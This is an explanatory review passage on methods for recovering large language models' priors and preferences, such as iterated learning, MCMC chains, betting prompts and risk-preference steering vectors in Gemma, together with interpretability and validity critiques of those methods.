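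Zhu and Griffiths started the coin-task chains at 30%, 50% and 70% heads but reported the final estimates for all the chains together. The three starting values average 50%, so the pooled estimates would form a symmetric U shape even if the chains only repeated proportions. Comparing the three groups would have distinguished between the two explanations, because under repetition about 30%, 50% and 70% of the chains in the respective groups would end at all heads. Cui and Yu did not test GPT-4 Turbo, so their results do not show what happened in the original study.

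They did not test the colour task either. Their argument does not apply directly to it, because a colour chain contains no random data for GPT-4 to repeat. The colour chains also converged from different starting points, but as with the lifespan task, this does not rule out the possibility that the model gives the best answer every time.

Zhu's group has since used a wider range of starting values. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) studied the Trust Game, in which one player sends money to another, the amount is tripled, and the receiver decides how much to return. (Siyu Yan, the first author, is not the Haijiang Yan of the colour study.) Each model saw five past exchanges and predicted the fraction that a receiver would return, and the researchers used this prediction to generate the next five. They ran 270 chains of 30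 iterations for each of 20 models, with the chains starting from nine fractions between 0.1 and 0.9.

The chains typically met the R-hat threshold within 20 iterations. Each round contained 75 dollars' worth of decisions, so a model that only repeated proportions would have drifted slowly and left the nine groups far apart. The recovered priors differed a lot between models. GPT-4.1's prior was closest to the average of 37% that people return in experiments, while GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast expected less to be returned.

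The widths of these priors are less certain than their centres. Siyu Yan and colleagues describe each answer as the model's posterior mean, but the convergence argument requires a random draw from the posterior. If the model always reported the mean, the chain would still stop depending on its starting value and would centre on the right fraction, but its distribution would be too narrow. For a prior like the human one, the chain would give a standard deviation of about 0.078 instead of 0.114.

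The approach also assumes that models update on evidence roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found some support for this in the token probabilities of small open models. All of them initially favoured heads, and base models largely ignored a statement in the prompt that the coin was biased. Flips in the prompt had more effect. When a coin switched from 75% to 25% heads halfway through 100 flips, the models' probabilities followed a Bayesian calculation that gradually discounts older flips. This shows that a model can give a sensible probability for the next flip, but not that it can draw a random estimate of the coin's bias, which iterated learning requires.

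### When the model's answers contradict one another

Gibbs sampling raises a further problem, because GPT-4's answers about hue given lightness and about lightness given hue may not fit any single joint distribution. Choi and colleagues address this problem for the chains in their own method, Large Language Gibbs.

Suppose two variables can each be red or blue. When the model redraws the first, it picks the second's color 90% of the time. When it redraws the second, it picks each color half the time, regardless of the first. No joint distribution has both properties, because if the second variable is independent of the first, the first must also be independent of the second. The chain still converges to a single stationary distribution, because every redraw gives each color some chance and the chain can therefore get from any combination to any other. If the chain picks at random which variable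 to redraw, the two match 70% of the time, the average of 90% and 50%. If it alternates, they match 90% of the time after a redraw of the first and 50% after a redraw of the second.

Convergence therefore does not show that the model has one coherent distribution. Choi and colleagues describe the distribution the chain converges to as a compromise among the model's answers. They prove that it equals the distribution from generating all the variables once, in random order, if neither the order of the known variables in the prompt nor the choice of last variable matters. They note that language models generally violate these conditions.

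They nevertheless suspect that the compromise reflects a model's knowledge better than a single pass does, and they tested this on sets of true and false claims. The model relabelled one claim at a time given its current labels for the others, and a majority vote over 25 samples decided each claim's final label. On sets of 64 claims about maths solutions, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B labelled 89% correctly, compared with 79% when it labelled each claim once in random order. The instruction-tuned version improved only from 82% to 84%. These results show that the chains are useful, but a sharpened distribution could also do well in a majority vote.

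For instruction-tuned models, whose probabilities may be unreliable, Choi and colleagues also tried replacing the redraw with a judgment. In the Barker variant, the model chooses between the old value and a new one, as in the colour study, so it still has to choose with the right probabilities. The betting variant removes that requirement. A program draws a random price between $0 and $100 and prompts the model to say whether it would pay that much for a bet that returns $100 if the new value is more plausible. A model that gives the new value a 75% chance should accept any price below $75. Since the price is random, it will accept 75% of the time, as the Barker rule requires, even if it always gives the same answer at the same price.

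In the test with simple number distributions, Llama-3.1-8B seemed to accept bets at random. A 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 that reasoned before answering came closer to the target but still made mistakes. For example, when the target was a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the model paid $88.92 to bet on 0.55 over −1.97. The correct probability is about 86%, so it should have refused.

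The wording of the bet may have been part of the problem. The prompt asked which value was "more plausible under the distribution", and 0.55 is certainly more plausible than −1.97. Taken literally, the bet is worth accepting at any price below $100, and the chain would then climb to the peak. Choi and colleagues, in their work on causal structures, instead told the model that one value was real and the other fake, so the model could be uncertain about which was real.

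### Letting the computer supply the randomness

The betting variant gets its random numbers from a program because models are bad at producing their own. Gu and colleagues made 1,024 separate requests for samples from simple distributions, and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 both clearly failed. In another test, they told newer Gemini models, up to Gemini 3.5 Flash, to guard four servers by inspecting each with equal probability. The models inspected at least one server so rarely that an attacker who knew this would succeed at least 96.6% of the time, compared with 75% against truly random inspections.

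Higher temperatures brought the results closer to the target, but even at a temperature of 10 they failed the statistical tests, and many answers no longer followed the required format. The models did much better when the prompt included a random number between 0 and 1 and they only had to convert it into a sample. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters could do this for random digits, and those with at least 8 billion could do it for a normal distribution.

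## Do the recovered preferences correspond to anything inside the model?

Even if a model chooses with the right probabilities, so that a chain recovers its preferences accurately, the recovered distribution could be only a summary of the model's behaviour. An economist can draw a demand curve from a shopper's purchases even if the shopper has never thought of one, and GPT-4 may likewise have no internal map of strawberry colours.

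Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, illustrates the problem with a driver called Maha, who has to collect her children from school from a new starting point. If she gets there, she may have used a mental map, but she may also have tried every street or happened to arrive by habitually turning right. Nor would failure show that she has no map, because the roads may have been closed. Yetman concludes that researchers cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a system uses a representation, so they have to examine its internal states.

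One way to do this is with a probing classifier. When a language model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. Researchers record the activations for many texts and train a small second model, the probe, to predict a property of each text from them, such as whether it is in English or French. If the probe succeeds on new text, the activations carry information about the property. But the model may not use that information, and the probe may rely on something that is only correlated with the property. Yetman cites probes that separated true statements from false ones but failed on negated statements, where some did worse than chance.

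In the colour study, Zhu and colleagues called their behavioural methods complementary to probing. A probe requires access to the model's activations and a property chosen in advance. A chain of choices works without that access and produces a whole distribution, but it doesn't show what happens inside the model. Researchers can use both methods on an open model.

### From 3,000 choices to a steering vector

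Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, 2025) examined this question in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. They first mapped its preferences among gambles that pay $0, $50 or $100. The probabilities of the three payoffs add up to 1, so every gamble is a point in a triangle whose corners are the three certain outcomes.

On each trial, Gemma chose between two gambles. The chosen gamble stayed, and a new one drawn uniformly from the triangle replaced the other. Uniform proposals are practical because a triangle has only two dimensions. As in the colour study, the two options appeared in random order and the prompt contained no earlier choices. If Gemma's choices follow the Barker rule, the chain samples gambles in proportion to how strongly Gemma prefers them. If Gemma had always picked the better gamble, it would have switched only about eight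 times in 3,000 choices and ended up near a guaranteed $100. Zhu and colleagues do not report how often it switched.

They smoothed the chosen gambles into a density over the triangle and compared it with the predictions of two theories of human choice. Under expected utility theory, a gamble is worth p₅₀·u(50) + p₁₀₀·u(100), where u is the utility of a payoff and u(0) is set to 0. Gambles of equal worth therefore lie on straight, parallel lines. Cumulative prospect theory, which allows for people's tendency to misjudge probabilities, predicts lines that fan out. By eye, Gemma's density did not match either theory.

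To find activations that varied with this density, Zhu and colleagues prompted Gemma to describe each gamble's appeal in one word and recorded its activations in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. They used these activations to predict the density at each gamble with Lasso regression, which penalises large coefficients and sets many to exactly zero.

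The coefficients form a vector β with one entry per activation. Scaled to length 1, this is the steering vector. While Gemma processes a new prompt, the researchers replace the activations h at one layer with

h + c · β/‖β‖

at every token position, where the multiplier c ranges from −900 to 900. This raises the regression's predicted preference by c‖β‖, which follows from the algebra alone. The experiment tests whether it also changes what Gemma does.

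The density measures how attractive a gamble is, not Gemma's risk preference. A 90% chance of $100 would appeal to both cautious and daring people. They would choose differently when the expected payoffs are equal, as between a certain $50 and an even chance of $0 or $100. The regression used gambles with different expected payoffs, so its vector may partly represent how good an offer is. Comparing only gambles with the same expected payoff would have separated this from risk preference.

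### The two comparison vectors

The first comparison used each gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure sum that someone values as much as the gamble. A person who would exchange an even chance of $0 or $100 for a sure $40 is averse to risk, since the gamble pays $50 on average. Zhu and colleagues asked Gemma for the most it would pay to play each gamble, starting with $100. They used the same gambles as in the MCMC procedure and ran the same regression on the answers.

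Like the colour study, this comparison is between asking the model directly and using a chain, but it has a better criterion. It tests which of the two vectors is better at changing the model's own behaviour, so it doesn't require assuming that the model resembles people. The stated prices gave a coarser map of the triangle than the choices did.

The second comparison, contrastive activation, doesn't use preferences. The researchers recorded activations for 20 risk words, such as "danger", "gamble" and "daring", and 19 safety words, such as "safety", "guarantee" and "prudence", and took the average difference as the vector. The lists are a rather weak baseline for changing decisions because most of the risk words name dangers rather than a willingness to face them. The risk list also includes "loss" and the safety list includes "gain", so the vector mixes risk with bad outcomes.

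### What the vectors changed

The first test used four choices between a gamble and a sure amount. Two involved gains: an 80% chance of $4,000 against a sure $3,000, and a 5% chance of $100 against a sure $5. The other two replaced the gains with losses. Zhu and colleagues read the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B" directly and defined steerability as

¼ Σ (p₊ − p₋)

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of choosing the gamble under positive and negative steering of equal strength, and the sum runs over the four choices. It is 1 if steering turns certain refusal into certain acceptance every time, and 0 if it has no average effect.

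Both behavioural vectors moved Gemma towards the gambles when added and away from them when subtracted, while contrastive activation had little effect. The sizes of these effects appear only in a graph, and no statistical test compares MCMC with certainty equivalents. The two vectors both worked best at layer 39, and contrastive activation at layer 41. The behavioural vectors were also fairly similar in the late layers, with a correlation of 0.64 at layer 41. For these choices, certainty equivalents may have worked about as well as MCMC.

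The researchers picked each method's best layer using the same four choices on which they reported its success, which inflates the results for every method. The published example lists the gamble as option A. If the gamble always came first, a vector added so close to the output could have made Gemma more likely to output the letter A without making it prefer the gamble.

The second test avoids the letters by having Gemma rate the riskiness of 150 real-world activities, such as bungee jumping or betting on horses, from 1 to 7. The table compares how far each method's vectors moved these ratings at that method's best layer. It also includes a repeat with the smaller Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. The entries are t statistics, which are large when one method beats another consistently across the activities. A negative number means the second method did better.

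| Comparison | 9B, positive steering | 9B, negative steering | 2B, positive steering | 2B, negative steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCMC against certainty equivalents | 2.41 | 16.07 | 55.63 | 100.00 |
| MCMC against contrastive activation | 88.95 | 11.40 | 35.35 | 11.47 |
| Certainty equivalents against contrastive activation | 38.90 | −16.70 | −27.22 | −89.19 |

MCMC outperformed the other methods in every comparison, which is better evidence for it than the colour study. Its lead over certainty equivalents was small for positive steering of the larger model, at about a fifth of a standard deviation of the differences between activities. Certainty equivalents did worse than contrastive activation in three of the four conditions, so the paper's statement that both behavioural methods "consistently outperformed" contrastive activation is true only of MCMC.

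These tests treat the 150 activities as the sample, but each method produced only one vector per layer, from one round of questioning. A second chain might give a somewhat different vector, so we can't conclude from the large t values that MCMC would do better again. The four choices were uninformative for the smaller model because it already picked the gamble every time.

Finally, the researchers steered Gemma's last layer while it completed sentences such as "I think cheating on an exam". Gemma described stealing a cable connection as "a slightly more minor offense" than some other thefts when the MCMC vector was added, and as "not ethical" when it was subtracted. The certainty-equivalent vector sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect. For example, Gemma described riding a motorcycle as "absolutely amazing" when the vector should have made the text more cautious. Zhu and colleagues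 present these results as word clouds and selected examples, without scoring the text.

### What successful steering implies

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, distinguish a "control handle" from a variable that the model itself uses. A vector is a handle if adding it changes the output. Before concluding that the model represents a concept, they would want evidence that the vector works on other kinds of input, affects that concept and little else, and combines sensibly with the model's other computations.

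The risk study offers some evidence on the first point. Its vectors came from small gambles without losses, yet they affected choices about losing $4,000 and ratings of bungee jumping. But the MCMC vector for choices came from layer 39 and the one for ratings from layer 8, so they are different vectors produced by the same method. In the early layers, the vectors also depended on how the researchers measured preference. The correlation between the MCMC and certainty-equivalent vectors was −0.63 at layer 1 and about zero at layer 10. If both methods had recovered a layer's single representation of risk preference, their vectors should have been similar.

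The researchers did not test whether the vectors affected anything besides risk. A vector that made Gemma more approving in general could make gambles seem more attractive and cheating seem less serious. Having the steered model rate the quality of films would be a simple check. The researchers also did not try random vectors of the same length, which would have shown how much of the change comes simply from disturbing the activations.

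Even a specific effect would not identify a unique vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that for small changes, steering by a vector v shifts the outputs by roughly Jv, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to each activation. If Jw = 0 for another vector w, then v + w has nearly the same effect as v. In two small models, they added random vectors at right angles to steering vectors for traits such as politeness, and this usually changed the measured traits very little. This shows that many vectors can have nearly the same effect, but it doesn't show that v is arbitrary, since most random additions may do nothing.

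A single vector also contains much less than the recovered distribution, which gives a preference for every point in the triangle. The vector can only raise or lower the predicted preference. Work on Othello-GPT, a model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, comes closer to showing that a model uses a detailed representation. Yetman recounts that researchers edited the activations to change the owner of one square, and the model's predicted moves then fitted the altered board. Researchers could run a similar experiment on Gemma by editing its activations to favour one region of the triangle and checking whether its choices changed only there.

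Another approach is to compare the shape of a model's behaviour with the shape of its activations. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven answers formed a loop with the days in order, and so did the corresponding output probabilities. Distances along the two loops correlated at 0.99. In a similar task about people's ages, the correlation was 0.999 along the curves but only 0.36 when the researchers measured straight-line distances between activations. Moving the activations along the loop of days took the model's answers through the days in order, while moving them in a straight line, as ordinary steering does, made the answers jump between non-adjacent days. Nobody has yet compared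 the shape of an MCMC density with a model's activations in this way.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the link between behavioural and internal representations needs more work. Their results make it likely that the choices contain information about directions that influence Gemma's decisions. It remains unknown whether Gemma stores anything like the density.

### The case for studying models as psychologists study people

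*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), which Zhu and Griffiths co-wrote, makes a broader argument for such experiments. It follows the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that one can study an information-processing system at three levels: the problem it solves, the representations and procedures it uses, and their physical realisation. The colour and risk chains belong to the middle level, which psychologists have long studied through behaviour.

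Considering what a model was trained to do can reveal weaknesses that an ordinary exam would miss. Language models learn to predict text, so they should do better when the right answer is common text. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29, which people write less often.

They also argue for indirect questions, because training can make a model's direct answers cautious. When prompted to match words with the names Julia and Ben, GPT-4 tended to give Julia "home" and "wedding" and Ben "office" and "management". When asked directly whether women are bad managers, it warned against stereotypes. MCMC is indirect in the same sense, since no single choice reveals the whole preference. But both kinds of answer could be genuine, and an indirect answer is more informative only if it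 predicts something else the model does. Ku and colleagues likewise say that finding a pattern in the activations is only a first step, and that researchers must intervene to learn whether it matters.

### An objection from small changes in wording

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, argue that models respond to similarities in text where people respond to meaning. Earlier researchers had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings and people's. Schröder and colleagues took 30 of the same scenarios and changed a few words, or even one letter, to change the meaning a lot. In one scenario, a man cut off an elder's beard "to shame him", which became "to shave him". People's average rating rose from −2.94, which is clearly immoral, to 0.48, while GPT-4o mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. The model also rated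 closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito as nearly as bad as closing it on an elderly neighbour. Some changes did affect its ratings. When a man "took" a wounded fighter's hand instead of breaking it, the model's rating rose slightly more than people's did.

Schröder and colleagues conclude that researchers must check a model against people in every new application. Xie and Qiu (2026), in *Simulating Human Participants with Large Language Models*, agree that models cannot replace human participants, but they distinguish using models as substitutes for people from studying the models themselves. In a study of the model itself, the mosquito result is a finding about GPT-4o mini.

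This answers the complaint that models differ from people, but the sensitivity to wording is still a problem. If a model's answers depend on how a question is worded, the recovered preferences may hold only for that wording. Researchers could test this by rerunning the colour chains with red, green and blue values instead of hue, saturation and lightness, or by writing "seven in ten" instead of 70% in the gambles. If the resulting distributions differed from the originals, it would be hard to call either one the model's representation.

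The names of human traits may also mislead when applied to models. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that psychologists calibrate their tests on human populations, so a model's score may not mean the same thing as a person's. "Risk aversion" is a useful description of a model only if it holds across tasks, and there is some evidence that it does. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) found that 50 language models had different but stable risk preferences in economic tasks, and that training models to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. A preference recovered from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct may therefore come largely from its final training, and the base model could have a different one.
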